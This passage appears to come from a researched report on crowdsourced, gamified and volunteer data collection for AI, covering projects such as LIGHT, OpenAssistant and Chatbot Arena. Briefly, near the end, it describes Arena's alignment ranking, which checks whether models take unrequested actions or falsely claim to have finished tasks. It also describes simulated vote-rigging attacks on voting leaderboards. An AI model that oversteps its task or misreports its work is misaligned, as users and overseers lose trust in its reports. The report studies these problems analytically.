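Zooniverse's volunteers raised similar questions about their own work. About a third of the platform's projects used machine learning by June 2025, according to Zooniverse's *Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning in Public-Engaged Research* (2025), and people on its message boards worried about ownership, transparency and trust. The platform held four workshops and surveyed its whole mailing list before each one. *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026) reports that opinions ranged from excitement to outright mistrust. In a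 survey with over 1,400 responses, the main concern was that AI would harm data quality. Respondents were self-selected, and Burgess and Blickhan do not present the surveys as formal research on volunteers' opinions.

The resulting framework took effect on 9 September 2026, and new projects must follow it to launch officially on the platform. Each team must state on the project's home page whether it uses AI, label the tasks that involve AI, and explain exactly how and why they use it. A sentence such as "we will use the resulting data to train a model" is not enough. Teams must also disclose AI-generated text or images, describe how they check for effects on data quality, and give volunteers a way to respond. If they train a model, Zooniverse expects them to report how well it works.

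The framework has two large gaps. First, Zooniverse recommends that existing projects review their descriptions but does not require changes. Second, projects must normally release their classification data within two years of launch, and Zooniverse admits that it has little control over what outsiders do with it. Some teams use licences to discourage commercial use. Volunteers can therefore make an informed choice about a project's own plans, but not about every model that may later be trained on their answers.

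### When AI answers in people's place

Volunteers can bring AI into a project too. Zooniverse tells them not to use tools such as ChatGPT for classifications unless a project explicitly allows it. Very few survey respondents said they had done so, although people who break a rule may be reluctant to admit it. Paid workers have a stronger incentive to use AI because they earn more by finishing faster, and Santy and colleagues warn that some already use language models to do their tasks.

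*Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?* (Hawking, 2026) describes a letter in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* from scientists at institutions including Cornell and Manchester Metropolitan University. They warn that AI-generated and AI-enhanced pictures are appearing more often on platforms where amateurs record the species they see. Moderators have caught several, but the scientists don't know how many have gone unnoticed.

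A fake picture can mislead anyone who uses the records to study where a species lives. It can also make bird identification apps such as Merlin less accurate, because they are trained partly on amateurs' records. If that happens, honest birdwatchers who rely on the app will submit more false records, and the next version will be trained on those.

Contamination may be even harder to detect in projects that collect judgments. A capable model will probably pass the seeded items that designers use to catch careless volunteers. If many volunteers consult the same model, their answers will also agree more often, so vote fractions will rise even though fewer people are judging independently. A project that collected preference judgments from these volunteers could train a new chatbot on the preferences of an older one.

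## Games and volunteer drives that built language and behaviour datasets

Most of the best-documented attempts to collect AI training data through games predate ChatGPT, so chatbot-written answers are very unlikely to have affected them. Several developers also trained models on the data they collected, which tests its quality more directly than measuring agreement between volunteers.

### A fantasy game that retrained its own characters

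Facebook's AI researchers built LIGHT, a text game set in a medieval fantasy world, as a game with a purpose. A player takes on a character and talks with another character, whose lines come from an AI model. Each side speaks six times. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) describe how they opened the game to the public, trained new models on what people wrote, and put those models back into the game.

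An automatic "dungeon master", named after the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game, awards stars for acting. It uses a model to rank the player's line against a large set of stored lines by how well each suits the character and the conversation so far. A place in the top 2,000 earns two stars, the top 1,000 three and the top 100 four. The stars count towards badges and a leaderboard. As in the ESP Game, this scoring rewards players for being predictable, because even a brilliant line scores badly if the model rates it as unlikely.

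The resulting training set contained 41,131 conversations, including 230,992 lines written by people. The whole project drew 13,188 players. The researchers used only the human lines as examples of what to say, because they assumed that an engaged player replies sensibly even to a muddled AI character. To check this assumption, they tested whether a model could pick out a player's actual next line from 20 options. It succeeded 86% of the time after training on human lines, and 74% after training on the AI's own lines.

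The researchers trained models in three rounds, adding more game data each time. Accuracy on players' conversations rose from 81.6% to 84.6% and then 87.6%. On conversations that paid Mechanical Turk workers had written for an earlier version of the dataset, it rose only from 87.1% to 87.7%. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the way players talk. Compared with the paid workers, players used "stab" 8.5 times as often and "hug" 3.7 times as often, and they mentioned crops about half as often.

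Santy and colleagues propose basing data quality on naturalness, meaning that people behave as they would without artificial constraints or incentives. By that standard, LIGHT's conversations are probably better than the paid ones. But how people talk in a fantasy adventure is a poor guide to how they would talk to an assistant about a tax form.

The researchers did not pay players but spent money on advertisements to attract them. They estimated that each utterance cost a fifth of the price on Mechanical Turk. Reaching the same accuracy with paid data cost more than eight times as much as with game data, partly because the model also learned more from each line of game data. These figures somewhat overstate the game's advantage because they leave out the cost of building and running it, and because the accuracy test used players' own conversations, which favours training data from players.

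#### Continued play as a measure of quality

After each conversation, players could start another or leave. The researchers assigned models to conversations at random and recorded how often players continued, which let them compare models at no extra cost. Between 68% and 75% of conversations led to another. Adding game data to a model's training raised this rate by 1.3 percentage points, give or take 0.7.

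The larger of two models lowered the rate of continued play by 3.2 points, even though it contradicted itself and strayed off topic less often. Paid workers who rated both marked 5.3% of the larger model's lines as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% of the smaller model's. Continued play evidently measures enjoyment, which is a sensible goal for a game character. A developer who chose an assistant this way could end up with a model that is more entertaining but less accurate.

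The stars also helped to judge training data, since the model learned more from conversations with higher scores. But even the lowest-scoring conversations had some value, and removing them lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 86.7%.

### Points for fooling a model or another player

While LIGHT's players only had to stay in character, players in *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) write yes/no questions that they hope an AI model will get wrong, such as whether a playing card can cut soft cheese. Fooling the AI earns five points, plus four for each of two suggested phrases that the player works into the question. The phrase bonus lets the designers steer players towards the topics and kinds of reasoning they want. If the AI answers correctly, the player still gets three points.

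Other players then answer the question without seeing the author's answer. The author loses three points if the game discards the question and two if the final answer differs from theirs. Talmor and colleagues say that this stops players from falsely marking the AI wrong. But on the published figures, a player who did so after using both phrases would keep 11 points (13 − 2), compared with three for marking it honestly, unless the game also took back the original award.

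The developers also planted questions with known answers, which made up one in ten of the questions that players checked, and a statistical model gave more weight to players who did well on them. They retrained the AI opponent five times so that players could not keep exploiting the same weakness. They kept 14,343 of 144,682 questions, or about 10%. Each cost $0.17 on average, roughly half the cost of a question in the first CommonsenseQA, which was not a game.

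Santy and colleagues cite this dataset as a success for gamification. Its players were Mechanical Turk workers who received $4.40 for every 300 points, so it is evidence that a game can improve paid work, but it can't show whether volunteers would have played. Of the 2,537 people who took part, 351 met the standard for inclusion, and just 55 of them wrote more than 85% of the final questions.

The developers began to notify players each day about questions that other people had rejected or answered differently, and introduced the three-point penalty. After these changes, agreement between authors and checkers rose by 4.8 percentage points, but the questions also became easier for AI, with the accuracy of one model, UNICORN, rising from 66% to almost 70%. Talmor and colleagues think players became reluctant to write questions that might be too difficult for the checkers. As in the ESP Game,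 scoring by agreement discouraged some of the contributions developers may want most.

#### A claim that is hard but not impossible

*Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game that handles difficulty more neatly. One player receives a random Wikipedia page, writes a true or false claim based on it, and highlights the evidence. Another player, the voter, sees two claims and has to spot the false one. The voter can earn up to 120 points, but the total shrinks over time and with each piece of evidence they request.

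If the voter chooses correctly, the claims' authors receive the points the voter lost along the way. A voter who finishes with 70 points therefore leaves 50 for the authors. If the voter chooses wrongly, nobody scores. Authors gain nothing from claims that are obvious, impossible or mislabelled, so they do best by writing claims that people can get right only after some work.

The players wrote 12,968 claims, and voters were wrong about 20% of the time. To check for accidental clues in the wording, the researchers trained a classifier to judge claims without seeing any evidence. It was right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. On FEVER, an earlier fact-checking dataset written by paid workers, the same method was right 79% of the time, because phrases such as "incapable of" often indicated a false claim. The game's scoring probably helped, since players earned few points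 for false claims that voters could spot from the wording.

These players were Google employees, and some received compensation that did not depend on speed or accuracy. A general audience might write weaker claims or lose interest in reading Wikipedia. The researchers also focused on how difficult the data were, which doesn't show that training on them would improve a model elsewhere.

A game can also limit how much its data depend on one AI opponent. *WinoGAViL* (2022), which collects associations between images and words, gives a player only one attempt to trick the model on each item, so the player can't keep adjusting an answer until it exploits a quirk of that model.

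### Does model-fooling data make better models?

Questions that fool an AI are clearly useful for testing it, but *Dynabench* (2021), a paper on a platform for collecting such questions, notes that their value for training is less clear. It cites a study in which models improved after researchers replaced ordinary training examples with the same number of model-fooling ones. In another study it cites, examples collected with a model's help did not reliably improve performance on new kinds of data.

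Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, hired Mechanical Turk workers to read short Wikipedia passages and write five questions on each. They randomly assigned some workers to try to fool a model called BERT, some to try to fool another called ELECTRA, and the rest to write ordinary questions with no model present. All received $0.75 per passage, and those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

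The researchers then built training sets of equal size, with the same number of questions on each passage. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another was a random sample of everything written in the attempt, including the failures. The third contained ordinary questions. They trained several models on each set and tested them on questions from other sources. The results for a third model, RoBERTa, were typical. The table gives the percentage of its answers that exactly matched the correct one:

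| Test questions | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on all attempts to fool BERT | Trained on successful attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (NewsQA) | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 41.3 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DROP, which its makers wrote to fool a model | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |

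Training on model-fooling questions improved performance on other model-fooling questions but usually worsened it on ordinary ones. The incentive changed what people asked about. In one comparison, ordinary writers produced 148 questions beginning with "when", and the set that fooled BERT had only 50, probably because BERT was good at finding dates. A model trained on the second set would have fewer examples of a very common kind of question to learn from. The disadvantage shrank when the researchers added 23,100 existing questions to each training set, so model-fooling data may work better as a supplement.

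The difference between the last two columns matters most for game designers. On most tests, successful attacks alone made a worse training set than a mixture of successes and failures. Players see the failures as wasted effort, and a designer may be tempted to delete them. Gamified Adversarial Prompting, for example, keeps only questions that players say the AI got wrong, and its effect on other benchmarks was mixed.

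#### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik's workers faced a model that never changed. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) suggested that the benefits might appear only after many rounds. Paid workers read a paragraph and wrote sentences that either followed from it or did not. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences a round for 20 rounds. The researchers then trained the same starting model on each group's sentences and tested it on about 1,000 sentences written by experts who had not tried to fool any model.

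Ordinary sentences gave the best results for the first four rounds, but then their benefits levelled off. By the end, the model trained on sentences from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. The sentences written to fool a fixed model also beat ordinary ones, by a smaller margin.

This result contradicts Kaushik's less than it first appears to. Wallace and colleagues used only ten paragraphs, so each group wrote 1,100 sentences about each one. People with no model to fool may run out of new things to write about the same paragraph, while trying to fool one pushes them towards less obvious ideas. Kaushik's workers wrote only five questions per passage, so repetition was much less of a problem.

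Wallace and colleagues also tested their models on new sentences about the same ten paragraphs, whereas Kaushik and colleagues used different subjects and sources. The Wallace study therefore gives good reason to collect model-fooling data over many rounds when a developer wants thorough coverage of a narrow area. It doesn't overturn the finding that such data can make a model worse on ordinary questions from other sources. A developer who wants a generally better model would be wise to also collect some ordinary data and measure performance on both kinds.

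### Recorded play in Minecraft

Video games can also supply demonstrations of behaviour. In the MineRL BASALT competition, AI agents attempt Minecraft tasks that have no programmed reward, such as finding a cave, making a waterfall and taking a picture of it, putting a pair of animals in a pen, or building a house that matches a village. A program can't easily judge whether a house fits the style of its neighbours, so defining success in these tasks resembles specifying good behaviour for a chatbot.

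*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) contains 13,928 videos of people attempting these tasks, or 361 hours of play. The recordings pair each screen image, captured 20 times a second, with the player's key presses and mouse movements at that moment. Building a house took people six and a half minutes on average, while finding a cave took one.

The dataset lists 95% of the demonstrations as successful, but this only means that the player ended the attempt instead of dying or running out of time. A player who built an ugly house and then ended the attempt would count as successful. The researchers suggest checking for simple signs of trouble, such as an agent that never moves while looking for a cave, but warn against training agents to improve these measures because they are easy to exploit. An agent rewarded for right-clicks, which usually place blocks, could click repeatedly without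 building anything.

People therefore had to judge the results. Sixty-five Mechanical Turk workers watched pairs of videos and chose the better performance in 3,049 comparisons. This took 273 hours, three-quarters as much human time as the demonstrations. The researchers combined the choices into a skill rating similar to a chess rating. Two human experts scored 2.43 and 2.17. The best agent from the 2022 competition scored 0.73, a basic imitation agent scored −0.32, and an agent that acted at random scored −1.35. The basic agent had learned something from imitation but was far below human level. These ratings are too old to show what current agents can do.

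Although the setting was a game, contracted players made the recordings, as with SIMA 2. Recording people who already play for fun would be cheaper, but their recordings would not come with a clear goal. A player who wanders past a cave, for example, may have been searching for it or may have been lost. Developers would have to work out the goal afterwards or ask players to state it, which would make playing feel more like a job.

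### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant is the closest volunteers have come to supplying all the human data used to train an assistant like InstructGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, answered them as if they were the assistant, rated messages and ranked competing answers. The project aimed to give researchers outside the large companies an open dataset. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

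The organisers split every conversation into small tasks. One volunteer might write a prompt, several others reply to it, and others again rank the replies or continue the conversation. If somebody left after five minutes, their work was still usable. The drawback was that volunteers could choose their tasks, and so many chose to write prompts that the organisers had to hold a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Of 66,497 conversations, 10,968 were complete and 52,159 consisted of a single prompt still waiting in the lottery.

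#### Points, rankings and trolls

Volunteers earned points for each task, with more for writing an assistant's reply than for writing a prompt. The points counted towards levels and towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Many of the points came later, and only if other volunteers ranked the reply highly. A reply could also lose points if others marked it as spam or voted it down. Delaying the reward discourages rushing and, as in any game that scores by agreement, gives people a reason to write what other volunteers will like.

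One game element, a progress bar on the page where volunteers wrote replies, seems to have worked against the instructions. The bar was intended to encourage longer messages, but the guidelines told volunteers to keep replies concise and not to rank them by length.

Several people ranked each set of replies, and the organisers merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. It counts how many people prefer one reply to the other in every pair, then accepts these results from the strongest to the weakest, skipping any that would create a loop. Suppose nine people rank replies A, B and C. Seven prefer B to C, six prefer A to B, and five prefer C to A. The method accepts the first two results and skips the third, so the final order is A, B, C. A reward model trained on that order would learn to score A above C, although five of the nine people preferred C.

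The guidelines required volunteers to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and to set aside their personal beliefs. This left less room for disagreement and probably made the rankings more consistent. The rankings therefore partly record how well replies followed the organisers' rules, not just the volunteers' own preferences.

The site removed messages that several volunteers had marked as spam and sent other complaints to human moderators. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received, so that a small team could find the worst offenders quickly. An automatic toxicity detector gave deleted messages higher average scores than the remaining ones, such as 2.0% versus 0.6% for obscenity. The low score for deleted messages suggests that moderators removed many of them for reasons other than toxicity, such as factual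 errors.

ChatGPT was already popular, and the organisers banned people they caught pasting its answers. They searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", which would catch only careless copying. They acknowledge that some AI-written text probably remains.

#### Who the volunteers were

The organisers surveyed volunteers through the project's channel on the chat service Discord and received 270 replies. Of the respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Their education and familiarity with AI varied. About 95% were glad they had contributed, though 41% found the tasks repetitive.

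The respondents were only about 2% of the volunteers, and active Discord users were more likely to see and answer the survey, so the true figures could differ considerably. But there are other signs that the volunteers were a narrow group. Most of the messages were in English or Spanish, English because the project began among English-speaking programmers and Spanish because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning had publicised it. A few very active people also wrote a large share of the messages. OpenAssistant had hundreds of times as many contributors as InstructGPT, but this did not make them representative of the people who would use an assistant.

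#### What the models learned

Kilcher and colleagues report that models trained on the data consistently beat the models they started from, though their own results are slightly less consistent. Falcon-40B's average score on a group of standard language tests rose from 72.3 to 74.0 after training on the best-ranked conversations, while the smaller Pythia-12B's average stayed at 60.3. The trained Falcon model also rated higher than ChatGPT in one comparison of chatbot answers, but scored 0.26 on another set of tests where ChatGPT scored 0.87.

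The volunteers' rankings were less useful than their written replies. The developers used the rankings to train a reward model and then applied reinforcement learning to a version of LLaMA, Meta's language model. The resulting model's chatbot rating rose from 979 to 1,068, but its score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Ouyang and colleagues had found much more consistent gains from the same kind of training.

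Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the difference lies partly in what people ranked. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers from an earlier version of InstructGPT, so the reward model learned to recognise that model's typical strengths and faults. OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers written by other volunteers. These answers contain few of the mistakes that language models make, so a reward model trained on them may score such mistakes badly when it is used to train a language model. The developers had not yet tested this explanation, but if it is correct, projects that collect preference judgments from the public should ask people to compare answers from the model being trained.

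## Preference votes from players and the public

OpenAssistant gave its volunteers written guidelines for ranking replies. Other projects ask much less of people, who just pick one of two outputs. A mobile game and a public website have collected preferences this way. The game rewarded players with in-game currency, and the website offers free use of AI models.

### Image comparisons in place of advertisements

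Many free mobile games include "reward ads", which players choose to watch in exchange for something useful in the game. In *GameLabel-10K*, Zhou (2024) replaced some of these ads in Armchair Commander, a historical strategy game, with image comparisons. Players read a prompt and chose between two images generated by the AI model Flux Schnell. They received in-game currency after every five comparisons.

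The comparisons only had to be a better way to earn currency than watching an ad. That is a much lower standard than the one for the ESP Game, which had to be fun to play.

Small design choices affected the answers. Zhou at first allowed ties, but removed the option because some players chose it even when one image was clearly better. Showing four images at once also failed, because players on phones couldn't make out details such as warped hands.

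Zhou mixed in seeded pairs to catch careless players. In these pairs, one image came from the prompt and the other from an entirely different prompt. New players began with seeded pairs. Those who did well gradually saw fewer of them, while those who did badly permanently lost access to the task and went back to watching ads. Only the seeded pairs counted towards a player's accuracy, so players didn't lose currency for having unusual taste.

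The weakness is that players could probably recognise the seeded pairs. An ordinary pair showed two images of the same subject, whereas a seeded pair might show a spaceship and a cat. The currency depended on accuracy on the seeded pairs, so a player who could spot them had no reason to think about the ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues advised making seeded items look like the others to prevent this.

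Over three weeks, 188 players made more than 16,000 choices, though a few players made a large share of them. About 6,000 choices were on seeded pairs, which left just under 10,000 usable labels. The average player was right on 74% of seeded pairs. The average rose to 83% when weighted by the number of labels each player supplied, because the least accurate players were soon removed.

Even 83% is low for such easy questions, since random guessing would score 50%. If all the errors came from guessing, players guessed on about a third of the pairs. Zhou suspects that many players didn't read the prompt closely and suggests a timer to slow them down. Players also struggled with prompts about obscure celebrities or unfamiliar art styles.

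Zhou estimates that the experiment cost the game about $8 in lost advertising, or less than a tenth of a cent per usable label. The estimate leaves out the work of building the system and any loss from giving away currency that players might otherwise have bought. Zhou tried to measure such indirect losses, but the game's revenue varied too much from month to month to do so.

#### Did the labels improve a model?

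Zhou then trained Flux Schnell on the images players had preferred and reports that it followed prompts better. The evidence is a handful of example images, with no score or blind comparison by other people. Image quality fell noticeably. Zhou attributes this to training on generated images, because training Flux on its own images, without using the players' choices, caused a similar loss.

That second experiment, which trained a model without players' choices, could also have tested whether the choices improve prompt-following, but Zhou reports only that model's image quality. Training on the choices also ignored the rejected images, so it used only part of each preference judgment. GameLabel-10K provides good evidence that players will label images very cheaply, but its evidence that the labels improve a model is weak.

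### Battles between anonymous chatbots

Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, is a far larger source of preference judgments. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed AI models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation shouldn't influence the choice.

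Arena borrows from games. Each comparison is a "battle", the reveal adds a little suspense, and a leaderboard ranks the AI models. Voters don't earn points or levels, so they are more like judges than players. This avoids rewarding people for agreeing with the majority, but it also gives them no particular reason to vote carefully.

### From votes to ratings

A simple percentage of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers use to train reward models, but with a rating for each AI model in place of a score for each answer:

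P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(rating of B − rating of A))

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 70 of 100 against C. The rating gap that gives a 60% chance of winning is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and the gap for 70% is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If C's rating is 0, B's is 0.85 and A's is 1.25. The formula predicts that A will beat C about 78% of the time, even though the two have never been compared. With many models and battles, no set of ratings fits the results perfectly, so Arena finds the ratings that make the votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

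The prediction for A and C can fail if the two sets of votes covered different kinds of prompts, for example if A beat B mostly on programming questions and B beat C mostly on poems. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) warn of this risk on Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, because the mix of prompts changes and old models drop out. They found that 205 of 243 public models had stopped or nearly stopped receiving battles, often without announcement.

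Like a majority vote, a rating doesn't show why people disagree. Model A might win 60% of battles because its answers are slightly better and voters are a bit careless, or because 60% of voters like long explanations and 40% hate them.

### What voters notice

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by asking graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, to judge a sample of the same battles. The students didn't know which model was which and spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of that difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

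The voters also saw less difference between strong and weak models. They preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of the sampled battles, compared with 89% and 87% for the two experts. GPT-4 as a judge agreed with the experts about as often as the public did, which weakens the case for using human votes only to save experts' time.

These models date from 2023, and their mistakes were relatively easy to find. A newer model's mistakes may be much harder to see in a quick comparison. People also often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to judge whether a confident reply is correct.

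In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji similarly found that judges shown deliberately flawed answers rated those with factual errors more favourably than those that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities helped when AI models were the judges, but it brought no significant improvement for crowd workers. Asking people to pay attention to accuracy may not help much if they have no practical way to check it.

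#### Length and formatting

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimated how much an answer's appearance affects votes. They added terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences in length and in the use of headings, bold text and lists. They measured the difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length, so the difference between 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) counts as about 2%, while the difference between 20 and 40 counts as 33%.

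Length had by far the largest effect. Once the researchers adjusted for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Arena's staff later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

The adjustment for style can also remove some real quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning. An experiment that varied only the length of otherwise equivalent answers would be more convincing.

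Even a mild preference for certain formatting among voters matters if developers train on their votes. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that a significant bias appeared when less than 1% of the training data favored a format. Public votes could easily contain a larger share of biased data.

### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh and colleagues accused Arena of favouring large companies. They found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and could choose which to publish. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

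Choosing the best of many versions raises a score even if the versions are identical, because every rating is partly due to chance. If the ratings of ten identical models have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

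Arena's operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical models' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. They also rejected a claim that private testing could add 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation whose authors had chosen the amount of variation themselves. They estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. They said any company could test privately under rules public since March 2024, and promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes came in.

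The operators are right that new votes remove the benefit of luck, but companies still benefit from choosing a version that suits Arena's voters. The operators think this is good because it helps companies find their best models, but that depends on whether voters' favourites are also better in ordinary use. Meta's Maverick model reached second place in April 2025, and users who tried it elsewhere were puzzled that it wasn't better. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, one possible reason is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

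#### Training on Arena's conversations

Singh and colleagues also measured how much access to Arena's data might help a model. They trained three copies of a small model with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from Arena battles. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copies beat a standard comparison model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. As with LIGHT, the data mostly improved performance on conversations similar to those in the data.

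The operators objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored the ArenaHard answers. This is a fair objection because a model trained on Arena data might score better with an AI judge than with people, even though ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's. The experiment also trained the model to imitate conversations instead of training a reward model on votes, so it provides little evidence of how useful the votes are.

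Familiar prompts may explain part of the gain. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month. The topics are also uneven. In one sample of 33,000 conversations that Singh and colleagues cite, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

### How many votes it takes to change the ranking

Hiding models' names protects the ranking only if voters can't otherwise tell which model wrote an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a determined attacker could often identify the model, and could then change the order of leading models with about a thousand dishonest votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds could be enough. Both studies simulated the attacks using old votes and didn't alter the real leaderboard.

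Arena already limited how fast people could vote and tried to block bots, and its staff worked with the first team on further defences, including logins. They knew of no real attempt at manipulation when that study appeared. But a company's reputation can depend on its place on the leaderboard, so companies have a much stronger motive to cheat than players competing for badges in a game.

Even without cheating, a few votes can decide which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes could change the top model. This is a worst case, since removing the same number at random would rarely matter, but buyers can still learn almost nothing from a very narrow lead. Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert judges and carefully written prompts,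 were noticeably more robust.

### Voters who became harder to please

Voters' standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

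The same voters became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the rise, although the study identified voters by network address, which different people can share. The rise also persisted after the researchers adjusted for prompt language and difficulty. They think people came to expect more as better models appeared, or learned to notice more faults.

But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of wins did not change. Comparisons were therefore much more stable than judgments of whether an answer was good enough. A developer who trains on "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from different years would mix different standards. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using votes from the same month on other unchanged models as a reference, a method any long-running project could copy.

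A vote for the better of two answers doesn't show whether either was good. If two models both give dangerous medical advice, one still wins unless the voter recognises the danger and rejects both answers.

### From research project to business

Arena had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024. By June 2026 it had 82 million votes and about ten million monthly visitors, according to the research firm Sacra. It became a company in April 2025 and began selling detailed evaluations that September, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). Its rival Yupp attracted more than 1.3 million users by offering free access to AI models, but closed in March 2026.

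The University of California's investment arm helped lead a $150 million funding round for Arena in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts its annual revenue at more than $100 million. Much of Arena's value comes from votes that people gave for free. It also earns money from AI developers whose products it ranks.

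Voters' answers can reach those companies in several ways. Voters agree to let Arena publish their data, and the site has released large collections of conversations and votes. When Singh and colleagues did their study, a developer could also request a fifth of the data from battles involving its own models. A developer that ran its models on its own servers saw every prompt sent to them. Singh and colleagues think companies probably use this material to improve their models, but they don't show how much any company has trained on it.

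Arena now measures more than preferences. In October 2026 it introduced an alignment ranking, which IT之家 describes in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The ranking assesses whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. People voting quickly could easily reward false claims of completion, because these look better than an honest admission of failure until someone checks the work.

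## Moral dilemmas put to the public: the Moral Machine and its successors

Arena's voters choose the better of two answers to their own questions. The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, asked the public a much narrower question: whom should a self-driving car kill when its brakes fail? Researchers have since used the answers to build a decision rule for cars and to test the moral judgments of language models.

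### The site and how it spread

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the site as a "serious game". In each dilemma, a car kills one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. A group has one to five members drawn from 20 types, including a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The player clicks on the outcome they prefer.

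The Moral Machine's dilemmas vary in nine factors. Six are the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car has to swerve to spare them, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These factors combine into about 26 million possible dilemmas, far more than an ordinary survey could sample.

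Players earn no points. After 13 dilemmas, the site shows them which characters they spared most and least and how their priorities compare with other people's. They can share this summary with friends. They get it whatever they answer, so, unlike the ESP Game, the site doesn't push them towards the majority's view. Some may still have answered to produce an amusing summary, but the results were similar when Awad and colleagues used only each player's first complete session.

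Awad and Dsouza say in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they modelled the site on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. It crashed 30 minutes after it opened. In October 2016 it reached the front page of Reddit twice, and popular YouTubers filmed themselves playing it. The team translated it from English into nine other languages. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions.

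### What players preferred

The team measured each preference with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, this is the probability that players spare the younger group minus the probability that they spare the older one, averaged over the other features of the dilemmas.

Suppose players judge 200 dilemmas between a young group and an elderly group. In 100 of them, staying on course would kill the elderly, and players spare the young in 80. In the other 100, staying on course would kill the young, and players spare the young in 66. On average they spare the young 73% of the time and the elderly 27%, so the AMCE is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. Weighting the two cases equally keeps any reluctance to swerve from distorting the age result.

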